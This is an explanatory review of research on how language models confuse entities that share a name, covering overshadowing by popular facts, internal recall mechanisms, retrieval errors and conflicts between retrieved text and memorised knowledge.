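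All the models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. Claude's error rate on the low setting was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field, rather than from fame. They could not inspect the training data, so this remains an interpretation. Fame may instead have two opposite effects, making the model more likely to choose a name but also more likely to know the fact that rules the person out. Under either explanation, how often a name appears is not enough to predict which answer the model will give. The scientists had different names, so the results bear more on competing facts in general than on shared names.

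### Recall of rare facts

A rare bearer of a name has a second disadvantage. Even without a popular rival, a model may not have learned much about it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the 8,913 references they received. For 16 models whose size is public, the quality of the references followed an S-shaped curve:

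quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ F − 5.19)

N is the model's size in billions of weights, F is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, and the overshadowing law would have to have the same shape. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

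The two factors explain about 60% of the variation among the 16 models. The study is observational, and the number of works on a topic only approximates how often the topic appears in training text. Smith and colleagues measured whether models could recall real references, but did not measure whether a popular fact had displaced a rare one.

The two kinds of failure seem to affect different subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on a real association with the subject from errors that do not. From the least popular subjects to the most popular, Llama 3 8B's errors based on a real association rose from 1% to 14% of answers, while its other errors fell from 94% to 34% and its correct answers rose from 5% to 52%. When a model knows more about a subject, it has more true facts to misapply.

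### Association without meaning

A model can often predict the next word without learning how the things named in a text are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) showed this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, using invented countries, cities and animals. They fine-tuned some models on plain statements, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton, each worded in ten ways. They fine-tuned others on text that gave the same facts only indirectly. For example, one line might say that Copperton is green and another that Andoria's capital is green, with other cities listed in other colours. The country then appeared alongside several cities, and its capital could be identified only by matching the colours.

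After learning from the plain statements, all the models answered every simple question correctly. But they gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" as after "The capital city of Andoria is not". They had learned that the words go together. On questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, they scored only 35–39%, while models that learned from the indirect text scored 81–93%.

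Zhang, Li and Wu then reset the changed weights to their earlier values, a few layers at a time. Resetting the middle layers removed most of the simple answers learned from plain statements, while the more flexible knowledge depended on the lowest third of the layers. These were fine-tuning experiments with 20 pairs of facts, so they do not show that everything a model learns in pretraining is equally shallow. Pretraining presents common facts in many more forms, though it presents rare facts in only a few.

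One case of overshadowing is a question in which the word "not" should change the model's answer but has too little influence. Zhang and colleagues saw this in OLMo, a model whose training data is public. When they asked it who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, its answer was Einstein.

Words in a prompt can also influence the answer too much. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this *semantic leakage*. When they told GPT-4o that a man likes yellow and had it complete a sentence about his job, it said he was a school bus driver. They wrote 109 such prompts, each with a matching version that left out the irrelevant detail, and checked which of the two completions was closer in meaning to that detail. Without leakage, each would be closer about half the time. In all 13 models, the completion of the prompt with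 the detail was closer clearly more often, by 77% to 23% for GPT-4o on one measure. Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without this training.

Some of this is harmless, since the prompt leaves the man's job open and he could be a school bus driver. The idioms are more relevant to shared names. After a sentence in which a woman gave a project the green light, GPT-3.5 made an envelope bright green. The context had made the meaning of "green light" clear, but the literal colour still affected the output. Facts about the bird might similarly influence an answer that is plainly about a team, though Gonen and colleagues did not test this.

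### Reducing the dominant answer's advantage

Zhang and colleagues' remedy for overshadowing, called CoDA, changes how software chooses the next token and leaves the weights alone. It hides the words of the prompt one at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without each word. If hiding a word barely weakens the likely answers, the model may be neglecting it. CoDA then scores each candidate token by

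log p(token | full prompt) − log p(token | prompt with the word hidden)

Take a question about the year in the 1940s when the Cardinals won the football championship, and treat each year as one token. Suppose a model gives 1946, a baseball year, a probability of 0.5 and the correct 1947 a probability of 0.3. When "football" is hidden, it gives them 0.7 and 0.05. The score for 1946 is ln(0.5/0.7), or about −0.34, and for 1947 it is ln(0.3/0.05), or about 1.79, so CoDA picks 1947. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the method works only if the word "football" already raises the probability of the right year, so it can't help if the model has never learned that year.

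The paper measures its headline gains against ordinary decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Llama 2 7B improved from 28.8% to 41.9% (13.1 percentage points) at completing proverbs with an unusual ending that the prompt specifies, and from 8.5% to 26.8% (18.3 points) at answering from a document in which the researchers had replaced the true answer with another. Mistral 7B improved from 21.6% to 49.5% (27.9 points) on the researchers' own synthetic test. Each is the best result on its benchmark, and some other gains were much smaller, such as 5.5 points for Llama on questions about the history of science.

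Even the improved models failed more than half the time on these three tasks, and CoDA worked less well as the popularity and length ratios grew, which is when users would need it most. Its effects on general tests were small and mixed. Llama lost 1.5 points on MMLU, a broad exam, and gained 2.2 on a set of ordinary search questions. None of the tests involved shared names or measured semantic leakage, which CoDA could make worse if it amplified a word unrelated to the answer.

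## How a model settles what a name refers to, layer by layer

The prompts "Cardinals lay how many eggs" and "Cardinals play in which city" begin with the same word, but the first is about the bird and the second is about a team. Because of the left-to-right rule, the vectors for "Cardinals" are identical in both, so the model has to settle what the name refers to at later positions, starting with "lay" and "play".

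If the clue comes before the name, as in "In baseball, the Cardinals play in which city", the name's vector can already represent the baseball team. Without "In baseball", the word "play" rules out the bird but fits both the baseball team in St. Louis and the football team in Glendale, Arizona.

Researchers study this process by measuring the vectors inside a model and by changing them. Measurements are correlational, so they can show that a vector contains some information but not that the model uses it. If changing a vector or blocking a connection also changes the answer, the evidence is causal.

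### From a name to a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete factual sentences, for example by adding "Apple" after "Beats Music is owned by". The researchers tested each model on about 1,200 sentences, all of which it completed correctly, and found that the process has three steps.

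The model first gathers information about whatever the name refers to, without using the rest of the sentence. A name often consists of several tokens, and only the last of them can attend to the whole name. The feed-forward blocks in the early layers add the information to the vector at that position. To see what the vector contained, the researchers converted it into probabilities for the next token, which a model normally does only after its last layer, and looked at the 50 most likely tokens. In the upper-middle layers, nearly half were words closely associated with the subject. For the retired quarterback Joe Montana, they included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

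Next, information about the relation, such as "is owned by", moves to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Attention at that position then extracts the matching fact from the name's vector. Geva and colleagues found causal evidence for this order by blocking attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the name in a few neighbouring layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They observed attention extracting the fact this way in about 70% of predictions, so the account is incomplete even for correct answers.

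When several things share a name, the first step probably gathers facts about more than one of them. GPT-2's most likely tokens for "Iron Man" included "Tony" and "Stark", the character's name, but also "comics" and the numbers 2 and 3, presumably from the film sequels. If "Cardinals" works similarly, its vector contains a mixture of baseball, football and birds, and the model has to use the rest of the prompt to select among them. Many knowledge-editing methods change what the model adds at this position.

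Sometimes a single neuron gives access to much of what a model has stored about an entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched the feed-forward blocks of Qwen2.5-7B for the neuron that responded most consistently to the name of each of 200 well-known entities. Nearly all of these neurons were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. For 131 entities, reversing the neuron's output damaged recall of facts about that entity without disrupting the model generally. For Barack Obama, the recall score fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump hardly changed.

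They then replaced the name in each question with "X" and activated the neuron at that position. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the right answer was among its five most likely tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. This too is causal evidence, though they chose the best activation strength for each entity separately, which inflates the result. Other models showed much weaker effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 5 of the 40 neurons that passed the first test also passed the second.

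Yona and colleagues suggest that these neurons represent an entity's identity and not just a string of letters, because "Paris" led to the same neuron in several scripts, and most misspellings of "Barack Obama" also shared a neuron. But in their full list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues took their measurements at that word. The neuron may therefore be responding to the word, even though the words that distinguish the club from the city come before it. They did not test two entities with exactly the same name.

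### Adding up evidence

The last step of recall is less selective than it sounds. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and many parts of the network contribute to that score. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) calculated how much each part added to the logits of the right answer and various wrong ones. They used 106 factual prompts, mainly with the model Pythia-2.8b.

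Some attention heads, the parallel comparisons within a layer, draw on the name and raise the scores of facts about it, whatever the question. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads draw on the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whoever the person is. Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward blocks at the last position mostly raise the scores of answers that fit the relation. The right answer usually scores highest because the name and the relation both raise its score. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top answer was "France", with "Belgium" second and "Paris" third.

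A model that works like this can give a sensible answer without settling what the name refers to. In "Cardinals play in which city", the name might support "St. Louis", "Glendale" and "red", while the rest of the question supports cities. "Red" is ruled out because it isn't a city. If the name is more strongly associated with baseball than with football, "St. Louis" then beats "Glendale", although no step has compared the two teams.

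The sum can also favour the wrong bearer. The bird often lays three eggs, and the baseball team won 11 championships between 1926 and 2011. Suppose the parts of the prompt "Cardinals lay how many eggs" add these invented amounts to the scores of two answers:

| Part of the prompt | "Three" | "Eleven" |
|---|---|---|
| "Cardinals" | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| "how many" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "lay … eggs" | 2.0 | 0.0 |
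| Total | 5.0 | 4.5 |

A lead of 0.5 makes "three" e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as "eleven". If "lay … eggs" added only 1.0, the totals would be 4.0 for "three" and 4.5 for "eleven", making "eleven" more likely by the same factor. The model would then have merged facts by giving a number from baseball as a fact about a bird. Current chatbots are unlikely to fail on such an easy question, but the same arithmetic could cause errors when the clue is weaker or the model has barely learned the rarer fact. It may also explain overshadowing, since a common association adds a large amount that a single distinguishing word must outweigh.

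Most of this evidence shows how much each part contributes, but not what would happen without it. In one causal test, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activity of the main relation heads, and performance did not fall on average, which suggests that these heads ignore the name. They did not try to measure how important each mechanism is. They also avoided prompts with more than one reasonable answer, so applying their account to shared names is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

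### How well the bearers separate

When the clue comes before the name, the name's vector can represent the right bearer before the model uses it. Sakata and colleagues measured how well this works in GPT-2, Llama 2 (two sizes), Llama 3 and Mistral, using about 160,000 sentences. They computed an average vector for each entity, formed a cluster around it, and compared the cluster with the entity's true mentions. Their score is 1 if the cluster includes every mention of the entity and no mentions of anything else.

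At their best layers, the models scored about 0.8–0.9 overall on ambiguous names, such as "Oxford" for the city or the university. Scores were lower, at 0.66–0.8, when one entity had several names. In the smaller Llama 2, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at the eighth layer. A simple classifier also identified entities from the vectors with a score of around 0.9, and did best about a fifth of the way through the network.

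The scores are correlational. Because the researchers entered each sentence twice, the scores don't apply to a prompt that begins with "Cardinals" and gives the clue afterwards. They may also miss some confusions, because the test can detect a mix-up between Barack and Michelle Obama only if both are in the data.

A further experiment tested whether a model can use the information in these vectors. The researchers took the vector of a mention of San Diego, for example, and inserted it in place of "X" in a question asking whether X meant San Diego or San Francisco. The larger Llama 2 chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is causal evidence that the vector carries usable information about which entity is meant. But an entity's clustering score correlated only weakly with success on this task (r = 0.18), so a model can evidently keep two entities well apart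 in its vectors and still give the wrong answer about one of them.

### When disambiguation comes too late

Timing may be one reason. In September 2024, a user told Google's Gemini that John was going fishing and had walked over to the bank. Gemini correctly said there was water there, because rivers have banks. The user then asked whether John, who had no cash on him, could make an ATM transaction "at this bank". Gemini said he could, since most banks have ATMs.

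*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) uses this exchange to introduce its race conditions hypothesis. In computing, a race condition occurs when processes run in parallel and the result depends on which finishes first. In a language model, the vector for "bank" takes in the clue about fishing over several layers, while the vectors for the words of the question take in information from "bank". If they do so before "bank" has come to represent a riverbank, they may pick up the wrong sense, and any later improvement in the vector for "bank" comes too late to change the answer.

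The experiments mainly used Gemma 2 9B and 20 ambiguous words. A typical prompt had a clue ("I am holding a fishing rod"), a sentence with the word ("I see a bank") and a question about which sense applied. The model had to answer both "Is it a geographical feature?" and "Is it a financial institution?" correctly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. It did almost perfectly until unrelated sentences from Wikipedia were added. With three of these, accuracy was 50% in the arrangement chosen for closer study. This isn't a typical error rate, because that arrangement was deliberately chosen for having accuracy near 50%.

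To follow a word's sense through the layers, the researchers copied its vector into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe it. In one text, "spring" meant a source of water. The vector from the input produced a description of a software framework called Spring, the one from layer 6 described the season, and the one from layer 8 described water flowing out of the ground. The unrelated sentences delayed this shift towards the right sense. When the model answered a question incorrectly, the word was also less likely to reach the right sense at any layer. Both findings are correlational.

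The causal evidence comes from blocking attention and from moving vectors between layers. Accuracy fell when Lepori and colleagues hid the clue from the rest of the prompt for five layers at a time, and rose when they hid the unrelated sentences. Both effects appeared only in about the first half of the network. Measurements of the last position likewise showed the difference between right and wrong answers emerging around layer 20 of 42, after which the answer was largely settled.

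Putting the word's vector from a late layer back into an earlier layer of the same prompt raised accuracy on the ambiguous words by more than 30 percentage points. The result held when the vector was kept fixed through the intervening layers, so extra processing can't explain it. In many cases the model had identified the right sense, but too late to use it when processing the question.

The size of the gain should be treated with some caution, because the researchers tried up to 121 combinations of layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any of them worked. Random noise helped far less, even with about 210 attempts, so the effect is real. But no single combination came close to a gain of 30 points, and a developer could not simply install one as a fix. The main blocking and patching results also appeared in Llama 2 13B, another old model.

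In these tests the clue came before the ambiguous word, and the model still often failed. "Cardinals lay how many eggs" is harder in one respect, because the clue comes after the name and so never reaches the name's vector. But the prompt is very short, with nothing between the name and the clue to delay the process.

Models that write out their reasoning can get around the timing problem. Once the model has written "the baseball team", those words are part of the input, and every later position can use them from the first layer on. But if the model writes down the wrong bearer of the name, those words will reinforce the mistake. Lepori and colleagues propose a change to the architecture with a similar purpose, adding connections that would carry the results of late layers back to early ones.

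### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A model can also decline to answer, depending partly on whether it recognises the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break each of a model's vectors into a few components from a very large set. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then looked for components that were active for one group but not the other.

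Some of these components separated known from unknown entities across all four types. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The components that separated them best were in the middle layers. This separation is only a correlation, but the researchers also found that changing the components changed the model's behaviour. Strengthening the unknown-entity component made the smaller Gemma refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity component led the model to make up an answer about a fictional player, Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly overall.

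These interventions were about twice the usual size of the whole vector, so they don't show how much the components matter at normal strength. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence by altering the weights so that the model could no longer produce the unknown-entity component, after which refusals fell sharply. They also found a link to the recall process. In the heads that extract facts, the unknown-entity component reduced attention to the name, and the known-entity component increased it.

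Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related mechanism, in which declining to answer seems to be the default. Some features (components of the model's internal activity) promote replies such as "I apologize". These features are active for questions in general, but features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball" because the familiar-name features suppress the refusal. Artificially activating those features for Batkin makes the model name a seemingly random sport. This is also causal evidence, but the interventions again have to be strong, and activating the unfamiliar-name features is not enough to produce a refusal about Jordan.

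Recognising a name can suppress a model's refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough led the model to decline.

The same thing could happen with a shared name. Suppose a user asks, "When was Michael Jordan, the teacher at my school, born?" The description follows the name, so when the model processes the name, it has not yet reached the words that identify a different man. The familiar-name features should respond as they do to the basketball player, making a refusal less likely. If Claude works like Gemma, they should also increase attention to the player's facts. The model might then give the player's birthday. The later words could still prevent this, either by activating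 the refusal features or by reducing the influence of the player's facts.

Each link in this chain has some causal support, but the whole chain is a hypothesis because none of these experiments used two people with the same name. It is consistent with the trivia tests by Kim and colleagues, in which inviting models to admit ignorance did little to stop them from misapplying facts they had memorised. A direct test would give obscure people famous names, vary whether the description comes before or after the name, and measure both the familiar-name features and the answers. If those features are equally active in both orders but the errors disappear in one, recognition alone can't cause the confusion.

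## How retrieval brings in the wrong bearer, and how memory overrides the right one

Retrieval should help with the rarer bearers of a name, because a model can read a page about an obscure musician as easily as one about a president. For this to work, the software has to find the right page, and the model then has to keep it separate from pages about other bearers and accept the information in it even if it has memorised a different answer.

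The query "cardinal lifespan" can go wrong at each of these steps. Most people who type it probably want to know how long the red songbird lives, but it could also refer to the cardinal tetra, a small aquarium fish, or to the cardinals of the Catholic Church.

### Finding the page

An older search method, TF-IDF, scores each page by the words it shares with the query:

score = Σ f(w) × log(N / n(w)), with the sum running over the words w in the query.

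Here f(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the page, N is the number of pages in the collection, and n(w) is the number of pages that contain w. Rare words therefore count for more. Suppose 1,000 of a million pages contain "cardinal" and 10,000 contain "lifespan". With base-10 logarithms, each "cardinal" adds 3 to a page's score and each "lifespan" adds 2. A page about the bird with 40 mentions of "cardinal" and two of "lifespan" scores 124. A long page about the St. Louis baseball team with 300 mentions of "Cardinals" scores 900 if the software ignores plurals, even though "lifespan" never appears in it. Real systems correct for page length, which makes this less likely.

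Many newer systems use *dense retrieval*. A neural network turns the query and each passage into vectors, and the software returns the passages whose vectors best match the query's. A passage about how long redbirds live can match "cardinal lifespan" without sharing a word with it. But the query's vector may represent the wrong bearer of the name, and this error can occur before the model that writes the answer has received any text.

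Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, measured how often retrieval brings in the wrong bearer of a shared name. They built about 7,300 "AmbER sets", each a group of people or things that share a name in Wikidata, with questions about them. Every question contains enough information to identify its subject. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" has to be about a trombonist of that name, not the president. BLINK, one of the four search programs they tested, still ranked the president's page first and the musician's sixth.

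The table gives the percentage of questions for which each program put the right page first. "Popular" means the bearer whose Wikipedia page has the most views.

| Program | People, popular | People, less popular | Other things, popular | Other things, less popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2 | 7.3 | 21.7 | 5.4 |
| DPR (dense retrieval) | 19.6 | 7.9 | 49.2 | 22.2 |
| BLINK (matches names to Wikipedia entries) | 40.5 | 24.6 | 44.7 | 24.9 |
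| Bootleg (matches names to Wikipedia entries) | 77.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 49.3 |

Chen and colleagues also counted how often a program ranked a page about another bearer of the same name above the right page. In every test, this error was at least twice as common when the question was about a less popular bearer. On questions about people, Bootleg's error rate was 3.7% for popular bearers and 28.7% for less popular ones. TF-IDF also favoured popular bearers, although it has no neural network that could have learned to prefer famous names. Chen and colleagues suggest that popular things have longer pages, which repeat the name more often, as in the baseball example.

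Seven volunteers, given about 120 of the questions and three candidate pages for each, chose the right page at least 97.9% of the time, while the programs managed between 43% and 80%. When the researchers gave the right page directly to the model that reads it, its results differed fairly little between popular and less popular bearers, so the search caused most of the harm in this test.

All four programs are old, and the questions came from templates, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current search engine would perform. The questions were also easier than "cardinal lifespan" because they indicated which bearer was meant. Only one Abe Lincoln plays an instrument, whereas the bird, the fish and the clergyman all have lifespans. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) uses the same groups of names in queries that leave the bearer open, to test whether software can detect the ambiguity.

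Dense retrieval still depends partly on the exact name. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that for a query containing "US", retrievers tend to score a document that contains "US" above an equivalent one that contains "United States". Similarly, if a query uses "cardinal" to mean the bird, a retriever could score an aquarium guide that calls the fish a "cardinal" above a page that calls the bird a "redbird".

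Memory can affect the search too, because developers build most dense retrievers from language models that have already learned many facts. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers, including two recent ones from the Qwen3 family. For each of 1,000 facts they wrote two one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer. One had the usual answer and the other had a different answer of the same type. They then compared two quantities:

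x = log p(usual answer) − log p(other answer)

y = score(passage with usual answer) − score(passage with other answer)

The probabilities in x measure how strongly the retriever's own network favours the usual answer before any search. In all eight retrievers, y tended to rise with x, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The correlations were weaker, at 0.13 to 0.30, when the passage with the usual answer was about a different relation and so did not answer the question.

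Avigad and colleagues found the same preference on a set of questions with several correct answers, where the retrievers favoured the one they had memorised. The effect is therefore not just a preference for true sentences over false ones. For "cardinal lifespan", such a retriever might favour pages that repeat the most familiar figure for the bird over a page with a newer estimate. Retrieved pages would then be a less independent check on a model's memory than they appear to be. But the experiment used very simple sentences, and only facts for which the network already favoured the usual answer, so the size of the effect on real web pages is unknown.

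### Reading pages about several bearers

A search may return one page about the bird and another about the fish. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested what models do with such a mixture. They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name, and looked for similarly worded passages about different bearers. A language model then wrote a question that each passage answers differently. This produced 36,098 questions with an average of 2.9 correct answers each.

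Lee and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories. The examples below apply the categories to the cardinals, with X and Y standing for the two lifespans.

| Category | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every correct answer, each with its bearer | "The songbird lives X years and the tetra lives Y years." |
| Partial | Some of the correct answers, with their bearers | "The songbird lives X years." |
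| Ambiguous | One correct answer, with no bearer | "Cardinals live X years." |
| Merged | Several answers, without keeping the bearers apart | "Cardinals live X to Y years." |
| No answer | None of the correct answers | "The documents do not give a lifespan." |

A merged answer would be especially hard to spot here, because animals' lifespans are usually given as a range. Lee and colleagues give a real example with two American senators named Grundy. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B combined them into one senator who served in 1929 and "again" from 1829, while GPT-4 kept them separate.

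Even with only the right passages in the prompt, GPT-4 gave a complete answer to only about 38% of the questions, and Mistral 7B to about 33%. Adding two worked examples raised these figures to 58% and 43%. The models struggled mostly with handling several bearers together. Lee and colleagues scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of each correct answer it contained along with the right bearer's name. All five models scored 0.70–0.80 when given one passage at a time, but below 0.5 when given several. Larger models were not reliably better, since Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 did worse than the two 7B models.

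When a retriever chose the five passages, an average of only 1.2 were the right ones, and GPT-4's score fell from 0.47 to 0.27. A model can't distinguish a bird from a fish with the same name if every passage in the prompt is about the fish.

The scoring can miss namesake confusion because it checks whether an answer contains each name and each fact, but not whether they are matched correctly. An answer that gave the bird's lifespan to the fish and the fish's to the bird would get full marks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and found no such swap in 600 answers they read themselves.

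Retrieval can also separate a sentence from the name of its subject. Search software often cuts pages into short passages, and a sentence such as "In captivity they live longer" could then be about either animal. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) describes a simple remedy, which is to put the subject of the original passage in front of each retrieved sentence. The label has to be specific, such as "northern cardinal" rather than "cardinal".

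*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) made the task more like a real search. Its dataset, RAMDocs, takes 500 questions from AmbigDocs and varies the number of pages that support each answer. It also adds irrelevant pages and pages in which a wrong answer has replaced the right one. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and none of the planted wrong ones.

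Under this rule, Llama 3.3 70B got 54.2% of a sample of AmbigDocs questions right, but only 32.6% of the RAMDocs questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 51.5% and 25.0%. Wang and colleagues then gave each page to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate before another copy combined their answers. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 63.0% on AmbigDocs, but only to 28.0% on RAMDocs.

Retrieval was still much better than memory alone. Without retrieved pages, GPT-4o-mini got 1% of the AmbigDocs questions right, because models tend to answer an ambiguous question for only one bearer of the name. Pages about the other bearers can counteract the model's preferred reading, but only if the search returns enough of them. When one answer had a single supporting page and another had up to three, performance with ordinary retrieval fell by up to 8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the better-documented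 answer displacing the other. The effect resembles overshadowing, except that the imbalance is in the prompt instead of the training text.

An answer can reasonably leave out a bearer. If nearly everyone who types "cardinal lifespan" wants the bird, an answer about the bird alone is more useful than one covering everything called a cardinal, as long as it names the bird. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about names with one dominant bearer. Both studies also used models well behind current ones. Newer benchmarks are harder in a different way. In *InteractComp* (2025), for example, the questions fit both the intended target and a similar distractor, so an agent (a model that runs its own searches) has to ask for the missing details.

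### When the page contradicts memory

Even if retrieval returns the right page and the model identifies it as being about the bird, the model may still give a lifespan from memory. A researcher can detect this by changing the lifespan on the page and asking the question again. If the answer is still the original figure, it can't have come from the page.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed this test, called *entity substitution*. In one passage, they changed the country on which the United States declared war in 1917 from Germany to Taiwan. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They used only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

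M = p(original) / [p(original) + p(substitute)]

Suppose a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time. M is then 20/(20 + 50), or about 0.29. M excludes the other answers, although they were common in these experiments and usually wrong.

The models were versions of T5 fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage. M was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning data and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in that data. On the fine-tuning questions, M also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion. Some of the altered passages were poor tests, since human readers picked out the expected answer in 82% of them, compared with 91% of the originals.

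Part of the cause was the retrieval during fine-tuning. The less often the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the more the finished model relied on memory. A model that regularly receives useless passages in training learns to ignore what is retrieved. Mixing altered passages into the training data made the model rely on the passages more, which cut M from 29.5% to 2.6% and improved accuracy on unfamiliar questions by 4 to 7 percentage points. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) later found that memorised answers were also rare in a model trained to read many passages at once, with ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another.

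More recent models usually answer from the document they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, supplying a one-sentence document with a wrong answer to each. In a second version, the model answered from memory before it received the document. A third version used 100 of the questions, with a prompt that warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the document.

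| Model | Document only | After answering from memory | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

These figures overstate how often a document overrode correct stored knowledge. Without a document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, and a model without the correct answer has little basis for rejecting the document. But in a further version, which only reminded the models of their earlier answers, GPT-5.5 still followed the document on 98% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Claude on 93%. A subject's popularity made a difference mainly after a model had committed to an answer, when Claude accepted the document for 95% of the least popular subjects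 and 72% of the most popular.

This reliance on retrieved text can cause errors when two things share a name. A model that relies on the retrieved text will use a newer figure for the bird's lifespan, as it should. But if the search has returned only the aquarium guide, the same model may give the fish's lifespan as the bird's. The guide and the model's memory would appear to conflict even though both are right, and always preferring one source would not solve the problem. The model has to recognise that the two sources are about different animals. Entity substitution doesn't test this, because it changes the answer but not the bearer of the name.

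Instructions are not always as effective as in Jeripity Venkata's test. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to ignore the accompanying passage and answer from its own knowledge. It got 89.2% right when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Telling GPT-5.2 to use only the passage also failed fairly often. It then scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its knowledge.

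The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Sun and colleagues used full passages, and took the plausible ones from questions with more than one acceptable answer. A model that followed such a passage failed to follow its instructions but did not necessarily give a false answer. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences with random wrong answers and warned the models about errors, which probably made the documents easier to reject.

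Small changes in wording can matter just as much. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the true fact. Larger models relied more on memory, with a correlation of 0.53. Some small models followed the text only because they had never learned the fact. Fame made 17 of the models more likely to answer from memory, but had almost no effect on Qwen3 32B, the largest. Rephrasing the question changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points in the detailed results, or 80 in the paper's summary, so a rate measured with one prompt is not a fixed property of a model.

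*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist a document most consistently when the fact changes over time or is disputed, and that this predicts resistance better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse, but tested mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, and used the number of edits to a Wikidata entry as a rough measure of change. If the first result holds generally, it is a problem for retrieval, because models may be most likely to resist a new page on the sort of fact that people most need to look up, such as the name of a football club's head coach.

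Memory affects how a model reads a passage even when the passage doesn't contradict what the model has memorised. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues found in *MemoReason* (2026) that models reason less accurately about a passage when invented names and numbers replace the real ones.

Fouilhé and colleagues converted the vectors at each layer into probabilities, as Geva and colleagues had done for names, and found that the answer from the page and the answer from memory separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This is a correlation, but other researchers have directly changed which source a model relies on. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes one study that shifted models towards the page or towards memory by removing selected attention heads. Another study found a single direction in one layer that controls how much a model relies on the page.

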